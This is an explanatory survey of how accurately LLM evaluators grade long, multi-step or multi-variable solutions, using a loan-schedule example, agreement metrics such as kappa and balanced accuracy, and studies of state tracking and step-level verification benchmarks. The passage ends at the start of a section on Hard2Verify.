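# How reliable LLM evaluators are on tasks with many reasoning steps or many variables, and what tools change

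## What an LLM evaluator does and how its accuracy is measured

An LLM evaluator is a large language model that scores, compares or checks the output of another system, usually another language model. Researchers also call it a judge, an autograder or a verifier. Developers use evaluators to rank chat assistants, grade exam answers, check proofs and code, and decide whether an AI agent has finished its task.

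Suppose a model calculates the balance of a loan over thirty months, with one line for each month. The interest rate changes twice and the bank charges two late fees. In month 12, the model starts from the balance of month 10 instead of month 11, so every balance from then on is wrong, even though the arithmetic within each line is correct. A second model, the evaluator, reads the thirty lines and has to decide whether the solution is correct. Without help, it has to redo the calculation, or at least check the values each line carries over from earlier ones, while keeping track of the balance, the rate and the unpaid fees. If it checks only the arithmetic within each line, it will accept the wrong solution.

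People use a model instead of an expert because expert time is slow and expensive. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, each comparison of finished work took over an hour of expert time on average. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), labelling the feedback that five models gave on faulty student programs took about 200 person-hours. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that an oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour. By contrast, Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, paid between $0.0016 and $0.162 per olympiad proof, depending on the model. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) puts one human review of a research proposal at $54.90 and one model comparison of two proposals at $0.0046. Ranking a pool takes many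 comparisons because every proposal is compared with every other. Even so, for pools of 30 to 70 proposals, the human reviews cost 346 to 823 times as much.

A low price does not show that an LLM evaluator is accurate. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader but do not consider it a full substitute for experts. It agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons, while experts agreed with each other on 71%.

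### Forms of grading

In pointwise grading, the evaluator marks a single output right or wrong, or scores it on a scale. In pairwise grading, it picks the better of two outputs or declares a tie. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a practitioner's guide, recommends pointwise scoring for objective criteria, such as faithfulness to a source, and pairwise comparison for subjective ones, such as tone. The choice matters in the loan example because, if two models both get the balance wrong, a pairwise evaluator can correctly pick the better schedule without showing that both are wrong.

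Pairwise grading also introduces a bias towards the answer in a particular position. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, and its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. In their main experiments, they therefore ran both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as a tie.

Either form can include a reference answer, meaning a solution or record that the graders take as correct. With a reference, the evaluator of the loan schedule can compare final balances and needs to recompute very little. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten maths questions, each with the answers in both orders. GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 trials under the default instructions, in 6 of 20 when it had to solve the problem before grading, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt contained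 a reference. The test is tiny and the model is old. GPT-4 had written the references itself in a separate run, so the improvement came from solving the problems away from the candidate answers, which had been misleading it. Grayzel found that, with references from human experts, the best cheap models graded proofs about as well as expensive ones, and suggests that this is because a reference leaves the evaluator with less to work out.

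*RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out that an evaluator marking student solutions must still deal with missing intermediate steps and partial credit, even when it has a reference. A rubric is a written list of what a good answer must contain. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes rubric-based evaluation as replacing one overall judgement with a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. For the loan, one criterion might be "applies the second interest rate from the right month" and another "adds both late fees".

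In step-level checking, the evaluator judges every step or finds the first wrong one, which in the loan schedule is month 12. One reason to check steps is that a correct final answer can rest on faulty ones. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026), a test of long chains of reasoning, models reached 14.5% of their correct answers through incorrect intermediate reasoning. A grader that compares only final answers would accept all of those.

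### Measures of agreement

Suppose experts have marked 100 solutions, 90 of them correct and 10 incorrect, and three evaluators mark the same 100.

| Evaluator | Correct solutions accepted (of 90) | Incorrect solutions rejected (of 10) | Raw agreement | True positive rate | True negative rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 9 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.59 |
| B | 88 | 2 | 90% | 98% | 20% | 0.24 |
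| C, which accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Raw agreement is the share of solutions on which the evaluator and the experts give the same verdict. The true positive rate is the share of correct solutions that the evaluator accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of incorrect solutions that it rejects. Cohen's kappa, κ = (P − E) / (1 − E), adjusts raw agreement P for the agreement E expected by chance. Evaluator B accepts 96 of the 100 solutions, and the experts accept 90. Two graders giving verdicts at random in those proportions would both accept 0.96 × 0.90 = 86.4% of solutions and both reject 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4%, so E is 0.868. Since P is 0.90, kappa is 0.032 / 0.132, or 0.24.

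All three evaluators reach 90% raw agreement, but they differ greatly in practical value. Keeping only the solutions that A accepts leaves one wrong solution among 82. Filtering with B leaves eight wrong solutions among 96, which is hardly better than no filter.

Jain and colleagues found this pattern when they had fourteen models judge whether feedback on faulty Python programs was valid. Human experts had found only about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but also accepted the least valid feedback (83.8%). The models date from 2025 or earlier and were tested on only one kind of task, so the exact rates may not carry over to newer models or other tasks.

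Failures can also outnumber passes, as they did in Grayzel's main sample of 200 proofs. A grader that failed every proof would have agreed with the human pass-or-fail decisions 71.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B agreed 87.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.68. These kappas show that the models' high raw agreement reflects an ability to tell good proofs from bad.

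A weakness of kappa is that it depends on the mix of correct and incorrect items. If half of the 100 solutions were incorrect, evaluator A would have a kappa of 0.80 instead of 0.59, with the same true positive and true negative rates. When nearly all items carry one label, kappa can be low despite near-perfect agreement. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its human validation labels and reports raw agreement with two alternative coefficients, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK would not distinguish the evaluators in the table above. For two labels, it equals twice the raw agreement minus one, so A, B and C would all receive 0.80.

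Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the true positive and true negative rates, which gives 90% for A, 59% for B and 50% for C. In one of their examples, 8.3% of 1,000 outputs break a safety rule. One judge catches 76% of the violations and correctly passes 85% of the other outputs, while another catches 57% and passes 92%. The second judge has the higher plain accuracy (90% to 85%), but the first has the higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). Averaging suits their purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave, but a user for whom a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm still needs the two rates separately. The two rates can also be used to correct a benchmark's reported pass rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows. However, they stay stable from one dataset to the next only if the errors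 are of similar kinds. For example, an evaluator that catches arithmetic slips but misses wrongly carried balances will have a different true negative rate whenever the mix of those errors changes.

Whether a score is good depends on how well experts agree with each other. The practitioner's guide calls a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 moderate. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional questions with expert-written rubrics, two experts marking the same criteria agreed with a kappa of 0.59. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the experts with a kappa of 0.60, so on these criteria it matched them about as well as a second expert did.

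A different measure, repeat agreement, is how often an evaluator gives the same verdict on an identical prompt. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 models as evaluators. The small model Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.99, but it was repeating a bias towards one answer position, which its verdicts favoured by 19 percentage points over an even split.

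### What "complexity" covers

Researchers describe a grading task as complex for at least six different reasons, all of which the loan schedule can illustrate. The schedule has thirty steps and three quantities to track together: the balance, the rate and the unpaid fees. Its look-back distance, the number of steps between where a value arises and where a later step needs it, is usually one, but a fee from month 3 that falls due in month 27 makes it 24. The length of the text can vary separately from the number of steps, since the same thirty lines could appear within forty pages of correspondence. The rubric might have two criteria or fifty. Finally, the request may be ambiguous. If it doesn't specify whether interest compounds monthly, two careful graders can disagree about a schedule that contains no errors.

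Experiments show that these properties can affect accuracy differently, although the experiments below tested models as solvers, not graders. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) asked people and models where objects ended up in short stories. People's accuracy in open recall fell from 87.2% with one stationary object to 65.0% with three objects whose movements were interleaved. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference. Two models with about 70 billion parameters stayed close to maximum accuracy in all conditions, on stories with at most four objects.

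In *CogniLoad*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025) independently varied the length, difficulty and share of irrelevant statements in logic puzzles, and found that length had the strongest effect across 22 models. Their difficulty setting still combines several variables, since it raises the number of people, attributes and conditions together. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* changed only the number of steps, from 5 to 50. The strongest models kept meaningful accuracy at 50 steps when they had to follow positions in space or symbolic pointers. On chains of relations, where A stands in some relation to B and B to C, every model's accuracy collapsed beyond five steps.

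A smaller problem can be harder than a larger one. *NOLLI* (2026), an English and Korean puzzle benchmark, includes kinship puzzles that become harder as the number of family links to follow drops from four or five to two or three. *OmniaBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that act through software, treats ambiguous requirements, large structured states and long evidence as separate sources of difficulty.

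Studies often vary one of these six properties, and other writers then cite them as evidence about another. Kaiser and colleagues make a related criticism of two long-text benchmarks, LongBench and L-Eval, which vary the amount of text without necessarily varying the depth of reasoning. A good or poor result on long documents is therefore weak evidence about performance on the thirty-line loan schedule.

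### What agreement on chat answers established

The practice spread after Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench in 2023. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn chat questions. Six models answered them, and 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. Leaving out ties, GPT-4's judgments matched the humans' on 85% of first-turn comparisons, and the humans agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two models were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were very unequal.

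Norman and colleagues repeated the exercise with their 21 models and found raw agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, their explanation for the gap, cannot account for all of it, because 85% agreement on three equally likely labels would give a kappa of about 0.78. Ties may explain the rest, since the raw figures leave them out and the kappas appear to include them. With ties included, GPT-4 reached 66% agreement, which on the same assumption would give a kappa of 0.49, within the range they report.

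Norman and colleagues compared evaluators on MT-Bench, which tests chat preferences, and JudgeBench, a set of 350 items labelled for objective correctness. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 were almost level on MT-Bench, at 84% and 85% raw agreement, but scored 66% and 96% on JudgeBench. MT-Bench therefore failed to show a large difference in how well the two models judge whether an answer is right or wrong. The study's overall ranking may not hold in normal use for several other models, because Norman and colleagues had switched off their built-in reasoning.

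In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) give a more general account of what such agreement does not prove. They use a term from the social sciences, convergent validity, which a new measure has when its results correlate with those of an accepted measure. Early work on LLM evaluators relied mainly on correlation with human ratings, which they argue are often questionable themselves. Their example is SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries whose annotators rated five summaries side by side on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies validated LLM evaluators against SummEval but had them use scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, or make pairwise choices, and some studies changed or dropped the definition of fluency. They also cite evidence that evaluators confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, so a good correlation may reflect something other than the quality being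 rated.

Their position paper mainly uses examples where people can reasonably disagree, such as summaries, data annotation and safety judgements. The objection to human ratings is weaker for a loan balance, which is either right or wrong, but their other concern, whether a measure covers everything it should, applies in full. One of MT-Bench's sample maths questions is to evaluate 4x³ − 9x − 14 at x = 2, which takes only a handful of operations. Agreement on questions that short does not test whether an evaluator would find the wrong balance in month 12.

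## Theory and controlled tests of following steps and tracking variables

### A constant error rate per step

Suppose an evaluator checks a solution one step at a time and rejects the whole solution if any step looks wrong. If it wrongly rejects each correct step with probability ε, independently of the other steps, it passes a correct n-step solution with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 1%, it passes a correct 10-step solution 90% of the time, a correct version of the thirty-month loan schedule 74% of the time, and a correct 40-step solution 67% of the time.

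Length has the opposite effect on the true negative rate, raising it. If exactly one step is wrong, and the evaluator catches it with probability c and wrongly flags each sound step with probability ε, it rejects the solution with probability 1 − (1 − c)(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹. With c = 50% and ε = 1%, this is 54% for 10 steps and 66% for 40. This happens because the evaluator has more chances to raise a false alarm on a sound step, although it is no better at finding the error. A benchmark that records only the overall verdict counts such a false alarm as a success.

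The formula also implies that small reductions in ε matter. If ε falls from 1% to 0.1%, half of all correct solutions still pass at 693 steps instead of 69. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the same point about models that carry out tasks, where a marginal gain in single-step accuracy can greatly extend the length of the tasks they can finish.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the error rate is constant. Errors are not independent if, say, the evaluator misreads a solution's notation and rejects six steps for the same reason. Errors then cluster in a few solutions, and more correct solutions pass than the formula predicts. If later steps are harder to check than earlier ones, the error rate rises and fewer correct solutions pass than predicted. There are theoretical reasons to expect later steps to be harder, at least for a model that has to track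 changing values.

### Tracking values with a fixed number of layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass each one through a fixed stack of layers. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention lets each token take in information from earlier tokens. Attention works well for retrieving something the text states outright. Tracking a variable's state is harder because its current value may not appear in the text and has to be worked out from a starting value and a series of updates.

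*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains the difficulty of tracking state by the network's limited number of layers. Each new state depends on the previous state and the latest input, so the network has to compute it in a higher layer than the one holding the previous state. After enough updates, no higher layers remain to compute the next state.

A model doesn't need a separate layer for every update. Mozer and colleagues cite proofs that, for some tracking problems, the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates. Some sequences can also be reduced to a single calculation. For example, an account balance after thirty deposits is the opening balance plus the sum of the deposits, so there is no need to calculate the balances in between. However, the proofs show only that suitable weights exist, not whether training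 will find them.

A model can get around the limit by writing out its reasoning. Once it has written down the balance for month 11, that balance is part of its input, and the calculation for month 12 can start from the bottom layer. Each token the model writes gives it another pass through its layers. However, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a written token carries at most log₂ V bits for a vocabulary of V tokens, or about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. The model must therefore either use many tokens to describe its intermediate results or work them out again.

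A model may also fail to use a value it has written down. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking to pick a secret number and answer guesses with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". It chose 42 in its written reasoning but answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

*Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) analyzes problems by how much information must travel from one part of the text to another. Its mathematical model cuts the input in two at an arbitrary point. The part after the cut receives a summary of *a* bits about the part before it, plus *b* individual tokens that attention selects. The network must prepare the summary without knowing what comes after the cut. A problem is easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of any length, wherever the cut falls, and hard if *a* or *b* must grow with the input.

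Looking up an item by its position and testing whether two strings are equal are easy in this sense, but deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links is hard. Schnabel and colleagues note that this path problem covers checking whether a conclusion follows from a chain of implications, and that following a value through a series of variable assignments in code is a special case of it.

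The paper's experiments broadly match its classification. GPT, Claude and Gemini models that answered without written reasoning did well on most of the easy problems at every length, but none beat guessing on the hard problems at length 200. Asking for up to about 250 words of reasoning helped modestly on short inputs. When they could reason without a limit, OpenAI's o3 and, to a lesser extent, Gemini 2.5 Flash did extremely well on the hard problems, sometimes using more than 10,000 tokens. This agrees with a theorem in the paper that, with written steps, a 2-bit summary and 3 selected tokens are enough for any problem a computer can decide, although the number of steps may be impractically large.

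For the loan schedule, this analysis suggests that the difficulty of evaluation depends on what the evaluator is given. Comparing a final balance with a reference answer is an equality test. Checking a full schedule in which each month uses only the month before should also be easy, because only the last line and one bit (whether an error has occurred so far) have to cross any cut. If the solution gives only a final balance and there is no reference, the evaluator has to rebuild the whole chain. These are inferences from the model, and Schnabel and colleagues warn that a language model can still fail on a problem that is easy in their sense for other reasons, such as how it splits text into tokens.

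### The Deterministic Horizon

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, make a stronger claim: beyond a certain number of exact steps, longer reasoning stops helping and a model should hand the work to a tool. Their attention-bottleneck theorem limits the number S of distinct states that a single attention layer can tell apart when it reads earlier text:

log₂ S = O(H · log₂ L · √d)

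Here H is the number of attention heads (units that each select what to read), L is the length of the context in tokens, and d is the size of the vectors that each head handles. The theorem assumes that the vectors the heads read are almost uncorrelated. A companion result describes tasks of roughly this size that transformers can solve. It also assumes that each head places 95% of its attention on a number of positions that grows no faster than √L.

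The theorem's limit applies to a single layer, and Guo and colleagues state that a network with many layers may exceed it through the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. The limit is also far too high to explain the failures they observed. With estimated dimensions for GPT-4o, it allows about 18,400 bits, whereas recording the order of 16 objects takes about 44 bits.

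Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and put the blame on an error rate that rises with each step, because attention spreads more thinly as the reasoning grows. They describe a rigorous link between this explanation and the theorem as an open problem. For GPT-4o, they set the error rate at step m to 0.02 + 0.001m. The probability of completing m steps without an error is then at most

exp(−0.02m − 0.001 · m(m + 1)/2)

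The model's reliability falls to 50% at about 22 steps, which the paper calls its deterministic horizon. With a constant error rate of 2% per step, it would take about 35 steps. For 95% reliability, the limit is two or three steps. Across the tested models, the 50% horizon ranged from 19 to 31 steps.

The curve fits the GPT-4o results closely, but Guo and colleagues estimated its parameters from those same results. A statistical test on 5,000 puzzles did favour a rising error rate over a constant one. The evidence for what causes the rise is weaker. The measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of it, and Guo and colleagues did not independently measure the decline in attention to key tokens that would have to account for the rest.

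The main experiment used a puzzle in which the model must find a series of swaps between neighbouring items that turns one ordering into another. On puzzles needing more than 20 swaps, twelve models solved between 17% and 42% by reasoning alone. With access to an exact search program, they solved between 76% and 94%, and the remaining failures came from formatting and copying errors between the model and the program. Telling the models how many swaps the shortest solution needed added 4 to 7 percentage points, while encouraging them to reason longer added about one. Results on practical tasks were similar. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 30% to 91% on software bugs that required it to track several files.

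This comparison measures more than state tracking, because the models had to find a series of swaps and the program found it for them. An evaluator that receives a proposed series only has to apply the swaps in order and check the result, which is how Guo and colleagues scored the answers. The tool therefore probably helped the models more than it would help an evaluator on the same puzzles. The gain is also an upper limit for solvers, since the program never made a mistake.

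Guo and colleagues base their claim that training cannot remove the limit on a single experiment, in which they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 5,000 worked solutions and its accuracy rose by 0.9 points. They also ran the reasoning models at medium effort, so the horizons for those models are lower bounds.

### Arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of following steps by removing the search. Each model received two numbers and a complete list of instructions, such as "S5 = S4 / S2", and had to give the final value. The study used 55,000 generated procedures of 5 to 95 steps and 15 openly available models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures.

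The study also varied look-back distance, from settings where each step used the value from the step before to settings where it could use values from up to seven steps earlier. Panda and colleagues report that this lowered average accuracy by a further 24 points. Their breakdown by distance shows a smaller drop, from 32% to 22%, with most of it occurring by a distance of four, but this breakdown appears to cover only outputs with visible intermediate values. Accuracy falls in both analyses, but the size of the effect is less certain than the 24-point figure suggests.

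Panda and colleagues checked each intermediate value from ten models that usually showed their work and identified the first error. Arithmetic slips were the most common first error at every procedure length. State-tracking errors, such as using the wrong earlier value or skipping a step, rose from 22.5% of first errors in short procedures to 36.3% in long ones. Using month 10's balance in month 12 of the loan schedule would be a state-tracking error.

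These figures can be used to test whether the error rate per step is constant. An accuracy of 63% at 5 steps implies a success rate of about 91% per step. At 95 steps, the same rate would leave about 0.02% of answers correct, but the measured figure is 20%. A constant error rate predicts the average share of steps completed before the first mistake much better. With a success rate of p per step, the expected share is (p + p² + … + pⁿ)/n. The table shows the 95-step result predicted in each case by fitting p to the 5-step result.

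| Measure | Measured at 5 steps | Success rate per step that fits | Predicted at 95 steps | Measured at 95 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers, 15 models | 63% | 91.2% | 0.02% | 20% |
| Share of steps before the first mistake, 10 models | 88.8% | 96.1% | 25% | 28.4% |

The constant-rate formula fails on final answers partly because the average mixes very different models. If five of the 15 models got each step right 99.5% of the time and the other ten 85.5% of the time, the formula would hold exactly for every model, yet average accuracy would be 63% at 5 steps and 21% at 95. At 95 steps, nearly all the correct answers would come from the five better models. The actual models' overall accuracy ranged from 1.5% for Mistral 7B to 60% for GPT-OSS-120B, so no single error rate could describe them all.

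Each model's results also mix easier and harder procedures. Accuracy was 35 points higher on procedures that used only addition or only subtraction than on those that used only multiplication or only division. Some addition procedures also had a shortcut. At the shortest look-back distance, every step adds the second input to the running total, so the answer is the first input plus a multiple of the second. A model that uses this shortcut can skip the intermediate steps, so its accuracy need not fall geometrically with length.

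Other failures have little to do with the individual steps. Of the wrong responses to 5-step procedures, 29% contained no readable answer, partly because the instructions required all the intermediate steps but also required the output to contain only the final answer. Such a failure happens once per response, but when it lowers the 5-step score, the formula wrongly treats it as an error that repeats at every step.

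For seven of the ten models, between 12% and 20% of responses reached the correct answer despite a wrong intermediate value. This can happen because some values are never used again. In one procedure that Panda and colleagues print, the model computes S6 but uses only S2 and S5 to get the final answer.

The results on steps before the first mistake are closer to a constant error rate, but they too are averages over several models. Averaging makes the error rate appear to fall with length, because the weaker models have already failed by the later steps. This can partly hide a rise in each model's own error rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that accuracy per step declined as tasks grew longer. It attributes part of the decline to the models' earlier mistakes, since models were more likely to err when their previous errors were still in the text. Larger models had the same problem,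 and reasoning before answering reduced it.

An evaluator reading a flawed solution also has errors in its input, though another system made them. These experiments do not show whether such errors affect the evaluator in the same way.

### Number of variables and room for written work

Panda and colleagues asked for written steps, while Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, compared performance with and without them on the same problems. Each problem gives three people some points, lists gains, losses and transfers, and asks for one person's final score. In the main condition, the model had to reply with only a number, in at most 16 tokens. The 18 models without a reasoning mode averaged 85% accuracy on separate problems with a single update, but 32% on problems with three to seven updates. No model exceeded 10% on problems with 50 or more updates.

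When the models were instructed to write out their steps and had 512 tokens to do so, accuracy on the problems with three to seven updates rose to 88%. Most of the improvement came from the instruction. Raising the limit to 512 tokens alone added 195 correct answers out of 1,080, and the instruction added another 400.

The 32% is partly due to the strict format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 because all its replies hit the 16-token limit, and it scored 60 out of 60 with the larger limit. But Llama 3.3 70B was cut off only once and still went from 31 correct answers to 60 when it wrote out its steps. GPT-5.2 got 56 of the 60 right without writing out any steps, but only 21 of 140 on longer lists with 10 to 100 updates.

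This matters for evaluators because many grading prompts ask only for a verdict or a score. A model that replies "correct" straight away has to do its checking under the same restrictions. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 graded maths answers better when it solved the problems first, which is consistent with this, although their test was very small.

Evidence about the number of variables is weaker than evidence about the number of steps. Hou and colleagues asked for the final scores of one, two or four people at once. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 29% to 25% and then 23%, but the lists also grew from 6 updates to 8 and then 12. In a control condition, the updates affected only people the question did not ask about, so the correct answers were the starting scores. Llama 3.3 70B got 53 of 60 right in the control and 4 of 60 when it had to follow the updates. GPT-5.2 got all 60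 right in both conditions.

In a better-controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues gave a one-billion-parameter model a list of assignments to one, two, four or eight registers (variables that each hold a 0 or a 1), then asked for the latest value of one register. Every list had 16 assignments and 180 tokens, so only the number of registers changed. In a further test, they kept eight registers and overwrote each one two, four or eight times.

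These tests evaluated a modified transformer that feeds the output of its top layer back into the bottom layer at the next token. Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the queried value from the network's internal activity at each layer. The feedback made the value easier to read in the lower layers. With more overwriting, feedback at the last token alone helped less, and feedback throughout the list worked best. This fits the account in which a standard transformer's state moves up through the layers. The classifiers don't measure whether the model would answer correctly because, as Wang and colleagues point out, information can be present in a network without affecting its output.

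Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty, using reasoning modes where available. Average success fell most sharply between the third and fourth levels. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all the problems and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%, while about half of Kimi K2 Thinking's attempts ended without a complete, readable solution. Models that did well on one puzzle did not reliably do well on another. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube level, but it failed early on several other puzzles.

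Several kinds of complexity increase together across the levels, so the study cannot separate the effect of more variables from the effect of more steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, each extra disk adds one object to track but also roughly doubles the number of moves in the shortest solution, which reaches 1,023 with ten disks.

The point at which accuracy collapses also depends heavily on the model's generation. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, described three people standing in a line and asked models where one stood relative to another after a number of swaps. Without written reasoning, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 95% with no swaps to 48% after two, which is no better than guessing, while GPT-4o's stayed at 96% or above from one swap to ten. The limits found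 in the newer studies, such as 22 steps for GPT-4o, will probably become outdated in the same way. The benefit of writing out intermediate values has lasted longer, appearing both in these older models and in the 2026 experiments.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

The models in all these experiments had to produce an answer, whereas a grader already has one, which makes its work far easier for some problems. Utsho and colleagues checked the Tower of Hanoi solutions with a short program that tracks the three pegs and tests whether each move is legal. The program does a small, fixed amount of work per move, even though most of the models could not produce a valid solution at the higher levels.

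*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a formal argument that checking an answer is essentially no harder than solving the problem when a question has exactly one correct answer, since anyone who can produce that answer can compare it with the one being checked. Solving can be much harder than checking, however, because someone who can only check might have to try an enormous number of candidates, unless P = NP (the unproven and widely doubted proposition that every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly).

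The advantage can disappear when many answers are acceptable. A solver needs to find only one and can choose a familiar method, while a grader has to judge whatever the solver wrote, including unusual solutions that are nearly right. For example, writing one correct sorting program may be easier than deciding whether someone else's convoluted program sorts every list.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) contrasts Sudoku, where checking a completed grid is much quicker than solving the puzzle, with questions that depend on specialised scientific knowledge, where the grader needs much the same knowledge as the solver. Freivalds' algorithm provides a shortcut for checking the product of two matrices, which the paper gives as a case with no shortcut. The algorithm multiplies both sides of the equation by a random vector and compares the results. This takes much less computation than repeating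 the whole multiplication, and after a few repetitions it has only a small probability of missing an error. The difficulty of checking can therefore depend on whether the evaluator knows a suitable method.

A model can also learn to check solutions without learning to produce them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. A one-billion-parameter model trained on valid and invalid routes learned to tell them apart but not to produce valid ones. A model that does poorly at solving problems may therefore still be able to grade them well.

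*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that, in long chains of reasoning, a solver has to find a full sequence of deductions that fit together, whereas a grader only has to check whether a given sequence is valid. In the loan schedule, for example, a grader can check month 6 using the balance written for month 5, so a slip in checking month 5 does not alter the figures it uses for month 6. A solver's mistake in month 5 changes every later balance. The 20% accuracy that Panda and colleagues found at 95 steps therefore probably understates the accuracy of a grader that can see all the intermediate values.

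The grader can still flag a correct line as wrong anywhere in the thirty lines, so the compounding formula still applies to its verdict on the whole schedule. It also has to compare each line with the right earlier values, or it will miss the wrong balance in month 12. If the solution leaves out the intermediate balances, the grader loses most of its advantage.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) suggests that checking steps tends to be easier for models than writing them, but the comparison needs care. Three models wrote solutions to difficult maths problems and then checked their own steps. Each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. However, a model that accepted every step would get the same score for checking as for writing, because its verdict would be right exactly when the step was right. The result therefore shows that the models did better than accepting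 everything, but not how many of the wrong steps they caught.

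## Checking worked solutions and proofs against expert labels

The controlled tests mostly asked models to carry out steps themselves. To measure how well models check other systems' steps, researchers collect model-written solutions, pay experts to mark them, and compare an evaluator's marks with the experts'. Depending on the benchmark, the experts find the first wrong step, label every step or grade the whole solution. If a test asked for the first wrong step in the loan schedule, an evaluator that answered "month 14" instead of "month 12" would get no credit, even though it had noticed that the schedule contained an error.

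Several of these benchmarks combine the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR) in a balanced F1 score, which is their harmonic mean:

balanced F1 = 2 · TPR · TNR / (TPR + TNR)

Balanced F1 is low whenever either rate is low. Evaluator B in the earlier table has a balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) of 59% but a balanced F1 of 33%. On a first-error test, a flawed solution counts as correct in the TNR only if the evaluator names the step that the experts marked.

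### ProcessBench and OPV-Bench

ProcessBench, released in 2024, contains 3,400 model-written solutions to maths problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. Human annotators marked the first error in each solution, if it had one. About 90% of the problems have a single final answer.

Recent models have little room left to improve on the easier half of this test, which is detecting whether a solution contains an error. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) gave the solutions to seven models and took the majority of eight verdicts from each model. Five of the seven reached F1 scores between 91% and 94% on detection, but between 74% and 80% when they had to name the exact step containing the error.

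Their F1 combines precision and recall on the correct solutions, and it is more forgiving than the balanced F1 defined above. If half the solutions are correct, an evaluator that accepts everything gets 67% on this measure and 0 on balanced F1. However, the five models' accuracy at detecting errors was also between 93% and 96%, so their high scores do reflect an ability to find errors.

Wu and colleagues attribute the high scores on ProcessBench to the age of its solutions, which came from models without a reasoning mode. Such models tend to make elementary mistakes. For their own benchmark, OPV-Bench, they collected stronger models' solutions to problems from school to undergraduate level, used another model to remove the dead ends, and asked experts to mark the first error in what remained. On its 2,200 solutions, the general-purpose reasoning models they tested detected errors with an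 F1 of roughly 74% to 77%, while a 32-billion-parameter model they had trained on expert annotations reached 83%. The experts had mostly annotated solutions on which earlier versions of that model gave inconsistent verdicts, so OPV-Bench probably contains more borderline cases than an ordinary set of solutions.

Showing evaluators the standard answer to each problem made little difference to most of them on ProcessBench, but on OPV-Bench it raised the general-purpose models' F1 for detecting errors by about 2 to 6 points. One plausible reason is that strong evaluators can already solve most ProcessBench problems without it.

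### Hard2Verify

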